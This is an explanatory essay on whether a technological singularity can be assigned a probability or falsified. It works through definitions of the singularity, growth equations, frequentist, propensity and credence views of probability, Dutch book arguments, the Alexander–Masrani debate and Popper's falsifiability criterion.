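# Whether a technological singularity can be given a probability or falsified

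## What a singularity is and what the two objections say

A technological singularity is a proposed transition in which machines that improve themselves, or technology that speeds its own growth, transform the world within a short time. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity goes to infinity or is undefined. People have applied it to human history since at least 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, about progress so fast that it seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Computer scientists, novelists and economists later used the word for different purposes, and Sandberg counted nine meanings in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009).

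A singularity would presumably happen only once. Some people conclude that nobody can give it a probability, and others that no observation could refute the claim that it is coming. Both objections concern forecasting method, and they would need an answer whether or not a singularity is coming. Their strength depends a good deal on how one defines a singularity.

### Three different events

Sandberg's main groups are the intelligence explosion, the prediction horizon and accelerating change. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had divided the field in much the same way in a 2007 post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog.

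The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one still. To find out whether this had happened, one would look inside the laboratories at which systems had built which successors and how much better each successor was. Good's definition does not require the wider world to look different on the day the explosion starts.

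For the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, by contrast, part of the singularity is a failure of forecasting. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he expected people to create greater-than-human intelligence, and he called the event a singularity because at that point "our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers had noticed this problem first, when their careful extrapolations ran into "an opaque wall across the future". To test for this version, one would check whether prediction methods that used to work have stopped working.

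The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses "Singularity" for the steep part of a trend of accelerating progress. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he claimed that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He was explicit that growth rates stay mathematically finite and that the "rupture" is only how things would look to people with present-day minds. In *Reinventing Humanity* (2006), he called the Singularity "a future period", which implies more than a single moment. He also rejected Vinge's wall because he thought people could already make meaningful statements about life after the Singularity.

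Any of these versions could happen without the others. Suppose an AI system designs a better successor without human help, the successor does the same, and after five generations the gains run out with the world economy barely changed. Good's loop would have run for a few rounds, but neither Vinge's nor Kurzweil's singularity would have happened. Or biologists might raise human intelligence far above its present range without anyone building Good's machine. Vinge listed that among his routes to the Singularity. Or technology might keep accelerating for sixty years with ordinary humans in charge. That would fit Kurzweil's curve, but Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential to the Singularity and expected only "a glut of technical riches" without it. Someone who gives "the singularity" a 10% chance, or who denies that it can be given a probability, has not made a definite claim until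 they name the version.

### The mathematical sense

Behind much of this talk stands one equation:

dx/dt = c·x^(1+e)

Here x is the level of technology (or of output, or of machine capability), c is a positive constant, and e measures how far growth feeds on itself. It is an ordinary parameter, not the number 2.718. With e = 0 the growth rate is constant and x = x₀·exp(ct), where x₀ is the starting level. This is exponential growth, the kind that compound interest produces. It gets very large, but it is finite at every date, so it has no singular date. With any e above 0 the growth rate itself rises as x rises, and x reaches infinity at the finite date t* = 1/(e·c·x₀^e). This is hyperbolic growth. The case e = 1 takes one line:

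dx/x² = c dt, so 1/x₀ − 1/x = ct, so x = x₀/(1 − c·x₀·t), which is infinite at t* = 1/(c·x₀).

If both curves start at x₀ = 1 with 5% growth a year, the exponential doubles about every 14 years. The hyperbola with e = 1 takes ten years to double, then five, then two and a half. These intervals keep halving and add up to twenty years, so its singular date is year 20. After five years the two curves are at 1.28 and 1.33, which would be hard to tell apart in noisy data. After nineteen years they are at 2.6 and 20. A smaller positive e delays the singular date (to year 200 for e = 0.1) but does not remove it.

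Kurzweil called his own curve exponential, or "double" exponential, and neither kind has a singular date. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, took a list of 27 milestones that Kurzweil had used, from the first stars to the internet, and found that their rate of arrival fits y = 2.054/(2029 − t), the case e = 1, almost perfectly. The fit depends, though, on judgments about what belongs on the list, such as counting the Renaissance as one milestone and the transistor, nuclear energy and Sputnik together as another.

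Even growth faster than exponential doesn't guarantee a date at which the growing quantity becomes infinite. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, considers growth in which dx/dt equals x·log(x). Here x eventually overtakes every exponential but doesn't reach infinity in finite time. In general, x reaches infinity in finite time if and only if the time needed for each further small gain, added up over all levels of x, is finite.

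Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects literal infinity, and Sandberg wrote that few, if any, find it plausible. The usual view is that some limit the equation leaves out takes effect before t*, so the formula must fail by t* at the latest. A forecast cannot be about the mathematical singularity itself, because nobody will observe x at infinity, though people could observe doubling times shrinking.

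### The two objections

The first objection is that a singularity cannot be given a probability. On one common understanding, saying that a coin has a 50% chance of heads means that about half of a long run of tosses will land heads. If probability is this kind of frequency, an event that can happen only once has no probability.

People often raise a milder objection, that it is too early to give a number. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen tried to work out what range of probabilities a sensible person could hold. One reader commented that any number was "extremely premature", partly because nobody has experience of the things that might get in the way. Nielsen replied that anyone who calls the idea nonsense is already asserting a very low probability. This seems right about confident sceptics, but it doesn't answer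 someone who declines to lean either way. Narayanan and Kapoor make a different objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that people can estimate the chance that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, but that the estimates are too unreliable to act on.

The second objection is that the claim cannot be tested. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a claim is scientific only if some possible observation could contradict it. Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". If there is no sign of a singularity in 2150, a defender can say that it is still coming or that it turned out to be impossible, and both answers are consistent with Vinge's sentence. But Vinge also wrote that if no singularity were coming, people should expect to see computer hardware stop improving, so evidence can count for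 or against some of his essay.

Which objection applies depends partly on how strong the claim is. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) distinguish those who hold that AI will inevitably transform humanity, among whom they place Vinge and Kurzweil, from those who hold only that it is likely to, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A claim of inevitability with no deadline is open to the objection about testing. Calling the transformation likely gives it a rough probability, so that claim is open to the objection about probability.

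Either objection can hold without the other, so answering one does not answer the other. A person can be 30% sure that a singularity will happen some day, and can use that number to decide how to save or vote, yet no observation up to any given date can contradict the prediction. The prediction that a clearly defined singularity will happen before 2050 can be falsified, because it is false if none has happened by then. But someone who thinks that probability means frequency will still refuse to put a number on it, since the period before 2050 happens only once.

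The usual reply is that any particular election, war or revolution also happens only once. People still forecast such events, and others score the forecasts against what happened.

### The forecaster's vocabulary

That reply uses some terms that forecasters define fairly strictly. A *credence* is a person's degree of belief, written as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who looks at the sky and thinks rain is rather more likely than not might have a credence of 0.7 in rain. A credence depends on the person and what they know, so it doesn't require many repeated observations under identical conditions.

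A *reference class* is a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to learn from, and the *base rate* is the share of those cases in which the event occurred. A couple who want to know whether their new kitchen will be late can ask about the builder's last twenty kitchens. If fifteen ran late, the base rate is 75%. They could get a different figure by asking about kitchens in houses as old as theirs. The base rate for revolutions also depends on which class is chosen, but there have been many revolutions to choose from. A singularity has no direct precedents, so it needs a broader class, such as "large jumps in the speed of economic growth". The essay *singularity part 2*, on the site of the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, takes this approach with only two precedents, farming and the Industrial Revolution, and calls its own estimate a shot in the dark.

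*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain, it rains about a fifth of the time. Calibration is a property of a whole record of forecasts, which can cover events as different as a coup, a by-election and a football result. A single outcome provides very little evidence about it, so rain on one "20%" day doesn't prove that the forecaster is bad.

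The last term is the *resolution criterion*, the rule, fixed in advance, that decides whether the event has happened. Two friends who bet on a white Christmas may disagree about whether a few flakes count unless they have agreed beforehand that, say, the airport weather station must record snow on December 25.

Nielsen's essay shows what goes wrong without such a rule. His event was that the world would become "utterly unrecognizable" within 100 years. He multiplied his estimates for the steps leading to it and arrived at a reasonable range of 0.2% to just over 70%. One commenter pointed out that the continents would still be there. Another thought that a visitor from before the Industrial Revolution would already find today's world unrecognisable, and that the singularity had in a sense taken place for his own mother, who could not use a computer. Nielsen agreed that the phrase was too vague,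 later said he regretted it, and restated the event as the human race losing its place as the most intelligent on Earth. He had estimated the probability before defining the event clearly. Under the original wording, two people could agree on every fact about the century and still disagree about whether the forecast had come true, and no scoring method could settle the disagreement.

The claim "world output doubles within one year before 2050", by contrast, can be checked. Forecasters choose a statistic, such as the World Bank's inflation-adjusted figure for world output, and agree that the event has happened if the figure for any year up to 2049 is at least twice the previous year's. Anyone can look up the result in 2051. The Foresight Institute's essay comes close to this form, predicting that economic growth will rise from roughly 5% a year to between 70% and 100% over about a decade in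 the 2020s, 2030s or 2040s. Growth of 100% a year would meet the criterion, but at 70% output would take nearly sixteen months to double, so a forecaster who had bet on the doubling would lose even though almost everyone would call the world transformed. The threshold is arbitrary, but all the forecasters know it before they give their probabilities.

The doubling of world output is precisely defined, but it is not quite any of the three events called a singularity. Good's machines could be designing their successors in 2049 while the economy grows at 4%. Deriving a probability of an intelligence explosion from a probability of the doubling requires a further argument about how quickly machine intelligence would raise the output of goods and services, and people who agree about the machines may well disagree about that.

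## Whether a single event can have a probability

Whether a one-time event can have a probability depends on what a probability is, and the mathematics doesn't settle that. The axioms in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* require only that no probability is negative, that the whole set of possibilities has probability 1, and that the probabilities of outcomes that exclude each other add up. They don't require an event to be repeatable. For example, an intelligence explosion, in Good's sense of machines designing ever better machines, either begins by 2100 or doesn't, and assigning any number p from 0 to 1 to the first outcome and 1 − p to the second satisfies all three axioms. But the lengths of the pieces of a sawn plank, as fractions of the whole, also satisfy them, so an interpretation of probability has to specify what the numbers measure.

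### Frequencies and propensities

The mathematician Richard von Mises gave a strict version of the frequency view in *Probability, Statistics and Truth* (1928). He began with what he called a collective, an endless sequence of similar observations such as coin tosses. The share of heads must approach a fixed limit as the sequence goes on, and it must approach the same limit in any part of the sequence that a gambler might pick out by a rule, such as every third toss or every toss that follows two tails. The probability of heads is that limit, and it belongs to the sequence as a whole. In von Mises's example of life insurance, the tables might give forty-year-old men a probability of about 0.011 of dying within the year, but he thought this described the group, and that the phrase "probability of death" had no meaning for one particular man.

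On this view, no single event has a probability, whether it is an intelligence explosion by 2100, the death of Mr Smith this year, the result of the next election or, strictly, the next toss of a coin. So someone who holds it can't treat the singularity as a special case. They could say that a forecaster's "30% chance of rain tomorrow" is shorthand for the share of similar days on which it rained, but they must then say which days count as similar. Choosing similar cases is a serious problem for a singularity (the section on base rates returns to it).

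Popper wanted to keep probabilities objective and still apply them to single cases. He proposed the propensity interpretation in a 1957 paper on quantum theory, because physicists want to speak of the probability of one result in one experiment. He set it out more fully in *The Propensity Interpretation of Probability* (1959). His main example was a long run of throws with a loaded die that lands on six a quarter of the time, with two or three throws of a fair die mixed in. The frequency of sixes in the whole run is a quarter, yet almost everyone would say that the chance of a six on one of the fair throws is a sixth. Popper concluded that probability is a tendency of the set-up that produces the throw to give certain results. A fair die would have this tendency even if it were thrown only once.

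The propensity theory lets a singularity have a probability but gives nobody a way to find out what it is. A propensity for an intelligence explosion would have to belong to a very large set-up, including the laboratories, the chip factories, the laws and everything else that affects the outcome, and nobody can run that set-up twice. Popper himself accepted in *A World of Propensities* (1990) that people often cannot measure propensities outside the laboratory, because the situation changes and they cannot repeat it. If the world is deterministic, the propensity of its complete present state to produce an explosion by 2100 is either 0 or 1.

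### Degrees of belief and the Dutch book

The philosopher Frank Ramsey, in *Truth and Probability* (written in 1926), and the statistician Bruno de Finetti, in *Foresight* (1937), took a probability to be a credence. De Finetti later wrote that "probability does not exist", meaning that it does not exist outside people's minds. He also treated every event as a single event, so a one-time event raised no special difficulty. He counted two tosses of a coin, for example, as two events, which someone might or might not judge to be alike.

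Ramsey and de Finetti tied degrees of belief to bets. Imagine a ticket that pays $1 if an intelligence explosion begins by 2100 and nothing otherwise. If someone considers $0.60 a fair price for the ticket, whether buying or selling, their credence is 0.6. Ramsey and de Finetti showed that anyone whose prices break the rules of probability is open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens.

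Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that the explosion begins by 2100 and also 0.6 that it does not. A bookmaker sells them both tickets at the prices they consider fair:

| | Explosion begins by 2100 | No explosion by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the "yes" ticket | −$0.60 | −$0.60 |
| Cost of the "no" ticket | −$0.60 | −$0.60 |
| Payment from the winning ticket | +$1.00 | +$1.00 |
| Total | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

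If the two credences had added up to less than 1, say 0.3 and 0.4, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets instead. The person would collect $0.70 and owe $1.

No combination of tickets guarantees a loss when the credences are p and 1 − p. Suppose the person buys a "yes" tickets and b "no" tickets, where a negative number means selling. They gain (a − b)(1 − p) if the explosion happens and −(a − b)p if it doesn't. For any p between 0 and 1, these amounts have opposite signs, unless a equals b and both are zero. So the person either wins in one of the two cases or breaks even in both.

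The bets are partly a fiction, and Ramsey knew that money measures belief only roughly, since some people dislike gambling and a dollar matters less to the rich. The problem is worse for a singularity, because someone who is nearly certain of one might pay only ten cents for the "yes" ticket if they expect money to be worthless afterwards. The argument can also be made without money, by scoring each pair of credences by its squared distance from the truth, with the true answer counted as 1 and the other as 0. The pair (0.6, 0.6) is off by 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whichever answer is true, and (0.5, 0.5) by only 0.50. Philosophers still argue about how much such results prove. *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems* shows that the theorems can be interpreted in several ways, and the conclusions about rationality depend on which interpretation one accepts.

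Even if fully accepted, the argument for coherence constrains probabilities very little. Someone who gives 0.01 to an explosion by 2100 and 0.99 against it is coherent, and so is someone who gives 0.9 and 0.1. No bookmaker can guarantee a profit against either of them. Coherence rules out only certain combinations, such as 0.3 for an explosion by 2050 and 0.2 for one by 2100, because every explosion by 2050 is also one by 2100. A bookmaker can sell a person with those probabilities the 2050 ticket for $0.30 and buy the 2100 ticket from them for $0.20. That person is down $0.10 and can't recover it, because whenever their own ticket pays $1, they owe $1 on the other. If the explosion comes between 2051 and 2100, they owe $1 and collect nothing, so they lose $1.10 in total.

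This freedom does little harm with coins, because two people who start with quite different views about a coin's bias will largely agree after a thousand tosses, so long as neither has ruled anything out. De Finetti used this convergence to explain why people who define probability as opinion agree so often. Singularities don't come in a long series like coin tosses, so the person who gives one a probability of 0.01 and the person who gives it 0.9 may still disagree widely in 2099.

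### Uncertainty without numbers

Two economists had doubted that such cases call for a number. Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), used "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the rest. A champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst, but knows roughly what share will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to build a bigger factory has no such figure, because the decision is too unlike earlier ones. Knight thought the manufacturer would still form an estimate, and a view of how far to trust it, but he denied that this was a measurement.

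John Maynard Keynes went further in *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), an article defending his book of the previous year. His examples of uncertainty included the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years and the obsolescence of a new invention. He saw no scientific basis for any calculable probability in these cases, and added, "We simply do not know." He observed that people have to act anyway, and so behave as though they had done the calculation. A singularity looks much more like these examples than like roulette, which Keynes did not consider uncertain in this sense. But his claim is about what the evidence can support, and someone can have a coherent credence of 0.3 in a European war without any scientific basis for it.

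Vaden Masrani, a machine-learning researcher who follows Popper, objects to assigning numbers to beliefs. He points out in *The Credence Assumption* that the case for coherence starts by assuming that every belief has a single real number attached. He finds this assumption in Cox's theorem, a 1946 result that derives the rules of probability from three premises: belief is a real-valued function, belief in "not P" depends only on belief in P, and belief in "P and Q" depends only on belief in Q and belief in P given Q. Masrani rejects the first premise and says that without it the supposed laws of rationality disappear. He is wrong that Dutch book arguments rest on Cox's theorem, since Ramsey made the argument twenty years earlier. But they do make a similar assumption, that a person has a single price at which they would both buy and sell a bet.

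People who decline to give a single event a probability may still have odds at which they would bet on it. In *Is P Doom Meaningful*, a 2024 debate between the podcaster Liron Shapira, Masrani and his co-host Ben Chugg, Shapira offered to put $1,000 against their $10 on that year's presidential election and let them choose the side. They accepted. Chugg agreed that he would stop wanting the bet if the $1,000 shrank far enough, but he insisted that this threshold was a very different quantity from one that a statistician calculates from data. That may be so, but the threshold is still a number that gives some indication of how strongly he believes his side will win.

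The most someone will pay for a ticket can be less than the lowest price at which they would sell it, and this is the idea behind *imprecise credences*, the modern form of Keynes's and Knight's view. Someone might pay up to $0.10 for the "yes" ticket, which pays $1 if there is an explosion by 2100, refuse to sell it for less than $0.70, and do neither at prices in between. Their credence is the range from 0.1 to 0.7. A bookmaker can't use the "yes" and "no" tickets to guarantee them a loss, because they will pay at most $0.10 for "yes" and $0.30 for "no", a total of $0.40 for a pair that is certain to pay $1. Nielsen's wide spread of reasonable values would be an imprecise credence if one person adopted the whole range.

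Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) raises an objection to such ranges. In a version adapted to this case, someone offers the person two bets, one right after the other, and tells them in advance that both are coming. Bet A loses $10 if the explosion happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both gains $5 for certain, and anyone with a single credence will want at least one of them. The person with the range can turn down A because it looks bad at 0.7, then turn down B because it looks bad at 0.1, and so miss a certain $5. They could accept the two bets as a package, but then something other than the range is guiding each choice. This seems to me a problem for using ranges to make decisions one at a time, but much less of a problem for using them to report honestly how little somebody knows.

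### Alexander's defence and two critics

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), argued for putting percentages on events such as a Mars landing before 2050 or the destruction of humanity by AI this century. Masrani and Chugg replied in *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, an episode of their podcast. They object to probabilities that no data or simulation constrains. They do not defend frequentism, and Masrani's research is in Bayesian statistics.

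Alexander first argues that percentages can express differences in likelihood that ordinary words miss. Reaching either Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050 is very unlikely, but reaching Andromeda would require new physics. Someone who wants to express that difference can invent new phrases and hope everyone understands them the same way, or use percentages, which everyone already knows. A space agency might well act differently on a 5% chance than on a 25% chance, though both are "unlikely".

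Masrani accepts most of this. In the debate with Shapira, he was willing to rate the strength of a belief on a five-point or ten-point scale, as patients do for their doctors. He objected to calling the rating a probability, because people then compare it with probabilities of another kind. His example was *The Precipice* (2020), in which the philosopher Toby Ord gives a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the next century and one in a million from asteroids and comets. Astronomers can base the asteroid figure on counts of asteroids and craters, but no such count is possible for superintelligences. Alexander had anticipated the complaint about the word and offered to say "shmrobability" instead, provided that people treated shmrobabilities exactly like probabilities. So he and Masrani disagree about how to treat the numbers rather than what to call them. Ord's two figures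 can be compared as statements of what he believes, and anyone dividing a budget between the two dangers will need some such comparison. But printing them in one column makes it easy to forget that they are not comparable as evidence.

Alexander has also argued that people can't avoid probabilities, because they act. In an older essay, which Masrani quotes in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Alexander imagines a president who learns that a flying saucer will land within a day. The president has no model of alien visits but will alert the military and not the banana plantations, and Alexander takes this to imply a judgment of probability. Masrani replies that the president would think of some options, criticise them with the help of advisers, and choose whichever survived. But "the aliens are unlikely to want bananas" would be a natural criticism for an adviser to make, and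 it is a judgment of likelihood. However, it only ranks one possibility below another, so the president can act on it without a figure for either.

Alexander also argues that the same probability can be given to events we know a lot about and events we know little about. He asks for the probability of heads on a fair coin, on a coin biased in an unknown direction, and on an unknown process whose two outcomes somebody has labelled "heads" and "tails" without revealing which is which. The answer is 50% each time, although we know a great deal about the fair coin and almost nothing about the unknown process. He sees no harm in this, because anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports an answer can ask. He makes the same point with the questions of whether vaccines cause autism and whether drinking monkey blood does. The right answer to both is "no", though dozens of good studies support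 the first answer and none support the second.

Masrani and Chugg call it insane that 50% should mean both "equally likely" and "no idea". The two coins differ in how evidence changes the probability of heads. Suppose the biased coin lands on heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and the two are equally likely. Its first toss has a 50% chance of heads. If it lands on heads, the chance that the coin favours heads rises to 90%, and the chance of heads on the next toss rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. The fair coin's chance stays at 50%. The bare percentage leaves out what Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), called the *weight* of an argument, which grows with the amount of relevant evidence whether the probability goes up or down. Alexander is right that one number can't be expected to convey both the probability and the weight, but his critics are right that a reader who sees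 only "10% by 2100" may well assume there is more evidence behind it than there is. A forecaster could add what news would change the figure, and by how much.

Alexander's third argument is that probabilities from forecasters with good records are useful. If Samotsvety, one such team, gives a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, an oil trader who uses that figure will do better over the long run than one who picks a number at random. Alexander thinks a number that can be used in every way like the chance of impeachment might as well be called that.

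Masrani's answer, written before Alexander's essay, is that good calibration is a fact about the forecaster. He used Alexander's predictions for 2019, in which 31 of the 37 statements Alexander rated at 80% came true. Masrani says one could have learned the same thing by having Alexander attach percentages to answers from a pub-quiz book, which contains nothing about the future. On his view, the objective probability of a single future event is undefined because there is nothing to measure. Popper devised propensities to avoid this conclusion, but his two followers agreed with Shapira that the world is deterministic, which leaves little room for propensities. Chugg adds, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, that he would rather judge arguments directly than rely on past performance "to gauge whether someone's arguments are good".

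The quiz-book point is correct, but it doesn't matter to the oil trader. To decide how far to trust a 17%, the trader needs a fact about the forecaster, just as a patient wants to know how often a doctor's diagnoses turn out right. That trust may not carry over to a singularity, because the forecaster's record has to come from questions that have already been settled, such as impeachments and elections. A forecaster who is good at those may be no good at questions about machines that nobody has built. The section on tournaments covers how well the best forecasters do, and over what periods.

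### The 50% claim

Alexander's most disputed claim is that someone with zero knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should put the probability at 50%. He immediately adds that nobody is in that position, since everyone knows that the world has lasted a long time and that most technologies haven't destroyed it. He puts the probability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 at 20%. The claim still matters because it suggests that people can start with a probability even when they know nothing, then revise it as they get evidence.

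If someone assigns the same probability to every possibility, the result depends on how they divide up the possibilities. If they divide the future into "a singularity by 2100" and "no singularity by 2100", a singularity gets 50%. If they instead use the versions in the previous section, the possibilities are an intelligence explosion first, a collapse of forecasting first, runaway acceleration first, or none of them. A singularity then gets 75%, even though the person has learned nothing new.

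Asking only yes-or-no questions doesn't help. If someone who knows nothing gives a 50% chance that the first intelligence explosion will begin in the 2030s, and the same for the 2040s and the 2050s, a bookmaker can sell them three tickets for a total of $1.50. Each ticket pays $1 if the explosion begins in its decade, so at most one will pay out. Applying Alexander's rule for the completely ignorant to every question would therefore violate the coherence that Ramsey and de Finetti required.

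For the mysterious process with outcomes labelled "heads" and "tails", 50% seems obviously right because Alexander stipulates that the labels are arbitrary and that the person doesn't know which is which. Swapping them would change nothing the person knows, so the person has no reason to give either outcome a higher probability. This reasoning doesn't carry over to "AI destroys the world" and "AI does not destroy the world", because those labels are not arbitrary and swapping them changes the question. The 50% depended on the arbitrary labels, and ignorance alone would not have produced it. A speaker in *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, an online dialogue, also argues that spreading belief evenly is tolerable when there are few possibilities, but that when there are very many, any starting distribution contains assumptions nobody meant to make.

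### Meaningful, justified, accurate

Someone who attacks the figure "10% by 2100" may be denying that it means anything, that there are good grounds for it, or that it is accurate. Von Mises's objection is about meaning, and Ramsey's tickets overcome it if they come with a resolution criterion. Masrani seems to want to make von Mises's objection too. When Shapira asked him for the probability of human extinction within a century, he called the question meaningless. But a little later he said that such numbers were only close to meaningless and that he would ask people for their reasons, which would make no sense if the numbers had no meaning.

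Masrani's better argument is about justification. In *The Precipice*, Ord starts from experts' estimate of a roughly one in two chance that AI will outperform humans at almost every task within the century. Masrani imagines replying, as an expert himself, that the chance is 0.00001%. Someone in the audience then shouts that both are fools and that the chance is more than three orders of magnitude greater than one half. The heckler's claim is incoherent, because it implies a probability of at least 500 and a probability can't exceed 1. Ord's and Masrani's figures are both coherent, so choosing between them requires a reason, and neither has yet given one. Keynes's remark about calculable probability and Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about unreliable estimates also concern justification.

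A forecast's accuracy depends on what happens, not on the reasons behind it. If an intelligence explosion begins in 2080, the person who said 90% was closer than the person who said 10%, even if the second person had better reasons. Someone who rolls a ten-sided die, gets a nine and announces a 90% chance has made a meaningful statement without any justification, and may still be more accurate than people who studied the question for years.

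## What falsifiability requires of a claim about one future event

A claim about a singularity is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it, and that depends largely on the claim's wording. The four sentences below can sound much alike in conversation. In each, "singularity" means an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, with a resolution criterion that everyone has agreed on.

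| Sentence | An explosion begins in 2040 | None has begun by the end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| A singularity will occur some day. | True | Still open |
| No singularity will ever occur. | False | Still open |
| A singularity will occur by 2045. | True | False |
| A singularity has probability 0.3 of occurring by 2045. | No contradiction | No contradiction |

### Some day, never, and by 2045

"A singularity will occur some day" has the same form as Popper's example "There are white ravens". Finding one white raven would prove the example true, but nobody can refute either statement, because that would require searching the whole world for all of time. Popper classed isolated statements of this kind as metaphysical, by which he meant untestable rather than meaningless.

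The claim that no singularity will ever occur is a prohibition, and one singularity would refute it. Popper thought that scientific laws were prohibitions too. The conservation of energy, for example, implies that nobody will ever build a perpetual motion machine, so one working machine would refute it.

These two sentences are negations of each other, yet only the sceptic's is falsifiable. That is no reason to believe the sceptic, just as being falsifiable doesn't make "Nobody will ever cure the common cold" more likely to be true. Popper's criterion separates claims by whether people could find out that they are wrong, so calling the singularity unfalsifiable is not an argument that it won't happen.

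Popper also noticed that an existential statement can become testable when a theory supports it. Chemists had looked for element 72 without success until Niels Bohr used his theory of the atom to predict several of the element's properties. Knowing what to look for, they then found the element, now called hafnium. A comparable theory of the intelligence explosion would have to predict something about machines before the explosion, such as how much each gain in their ability speeds up the next.

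A deadline makes refutation possible, provided that people accept the result. Popper knew that a determined defender can save any theory by adding an assumption, changing a definition or doubting the observer. He therefore made falsifiability depend partly on how scientists behave, and asked them to decide in advance not to rescue their theories in these ways. In *Science; Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) described how his friends who admired Marx, Freud or Adler saw confirmations whatever happened. Someone who claims in 2046 that the singularity came in 2040, but more quietly than expected, is doing much the same thing unless the resolution criterion allowed for a quiet one.

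A forecast for 2045 might assume that computers keep getting cheaper, that machines reach human level at research, that they can then speed up their own design, and that no war interrupts them. If 2045 passes without a singularity, at least one assumption was wrong, but the missed date doesn't show which, so a defender can honestly keep the rest and choose a later year. Popper did not object to revising a theory if people then tested the new version. But someone who moves the date every time it arrives is claiming only that a singularity will occur some day.

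The deadline can be counted from an event instead of being a calendar year. In *Can AI going FOOM be “surprised” and revised*, an online forum thread, one participant asked what evidence could surprise people who expect explosive self-improvement. Another suggested an AI of human or slightly greater intelligence that fails to improve itself much further. The questioner complained that this was like predicting the end of the world within a few years of spotting an antimatter asteroid heading for Earth. The complaint is partly right, because nobody can refute "an explosion will begin within five years of the first human-level AI" until such an AI exists. Once it does, the claim is false if no explosion begins within five years.

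### Testing a probability

Neither a singularity by 2045 nor its absence would contradict "probability 0.3 by 2045", since the forecast gives both some probability. Popper saw that the same problem arises with repeated events such as coin tosses. A thousand heads in a row would convince anyone that a coin is biased, but a fair coin could also produce such a run. The run would be extremely rare, but it would turn up eventually if the tossing went on forever. By the same reasoning, randomly moving particles would, given enough time, move for a while just as the law of gravity requires, so someone who could appeal to chance without limit could explain away anything.

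Popper's remedy was a methodological rule that scientists should never explain a reproducible effect as an accumulation of accidents. If a coin lands on heads 70% of the time whenever anyone tosses it a thousand times, scientists should stop treating it as fair, even though a fair coin could logically produce those results.

The rule leaves open how improbable a result has to be. Low probability alone can't be enough, because any particular sequence of twenty tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about one in a million, and one such sequence has to occur. The test would therefore reject the hypothesis that a coin is fair even when it is true. In the early 1970s the philosopher Donald Gillies proposed a falsifying rule that avoids this problem. In outline, the tester chooses a summary of the data, such as the number of heads, and marks off a set of results that are improbable as a group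 and each much less probable than the most likely result. If the result falls in that set, the tester treats the hypothesis as false. For 100 tosses, the set could be all counts below 40 or above 60 heads. If the coin is fair, the chance of a count in that set is about 3.5%, and even the most likely counts in it, 39 and 61, are each only about an eleventh as probable as 50.

Neither rule offers much of a test for a probability of 0.3 assigned to one event. An intelligence explosion by 2045 is not an effect that anyone can reproduce at will. Gillies's rule requires an improbable set of results, but the two possible results here have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. Nine independent events, each given a probability of 0.3, would allow a test, because the chance that none of them happens is 0.7⁹, or about 4%. Gillies's theory itself also requires repetition. *Gillies’ Philosophical Theories of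 Probability, Chapter 7* (2014), a summary of his later book, explains that he ties probability to random processes with independent outcomes and adds an axiom of independent repetitions.

A more extreme forecast is riskier. If someone gives an intelligence explosion by 2045 a probability of 0.001 and it happens, most people will conclude that the forecaster was badly wrong, even though the event does not logically contradict the forecast. They would not conclude this about someone who said 0.3, whether or not the explosion happened.

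People can also test a long series of forecasts about different events. *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World* (Dawid 2004) combines de Finetti's view of probability as personal opinion with Popper's falsification. Roughly, a theory that issues probabilities fails if the outcomes lack a property that was practically certain under the theory, such as long-run calibration. This tests whatever produced the forecasts, not the single figure of 0.3 for 2045.

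### Popper's case against historical prophecy

Popper also had an argument against predicting history that doesn't depend on the wording of the prediction. He used *historicism* for the belief that history follows laws from which people can predict its future course, and Marxism was his main target. He thought that his book *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) had mostly shown historicism to be a poor method, but in its preface he claimed to have refuted it. The argument, which *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out, has five steps:

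1. The growth of knowledge has a strong influence on history.
2. Nobody can use scientific methods to predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course that history will take.
4. So there can be no scientific theory of historical development from which to make such predictions.
5. So historicists are attempting something impossible.

Popper supported the second step by pointing out that people can't know today what they will learn only tomorrow. If somebody in 1957 had fully understood how the internet would work, that understanding would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. The argument seems to apply especially well to an intelligence explosion, which would consist largely of discoveries about how to build better minds. Popper's claim was narrower than the journalist Samuel Brittan suggested in 2005, when he wrote that Popper's book "puts paid to all attempts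 at futurology". Popper applied the argument only to the extent that the growth of knowledge affects events, and he accepted that economists, for instance, can test a theory by predicting what will happen under certain conditions.

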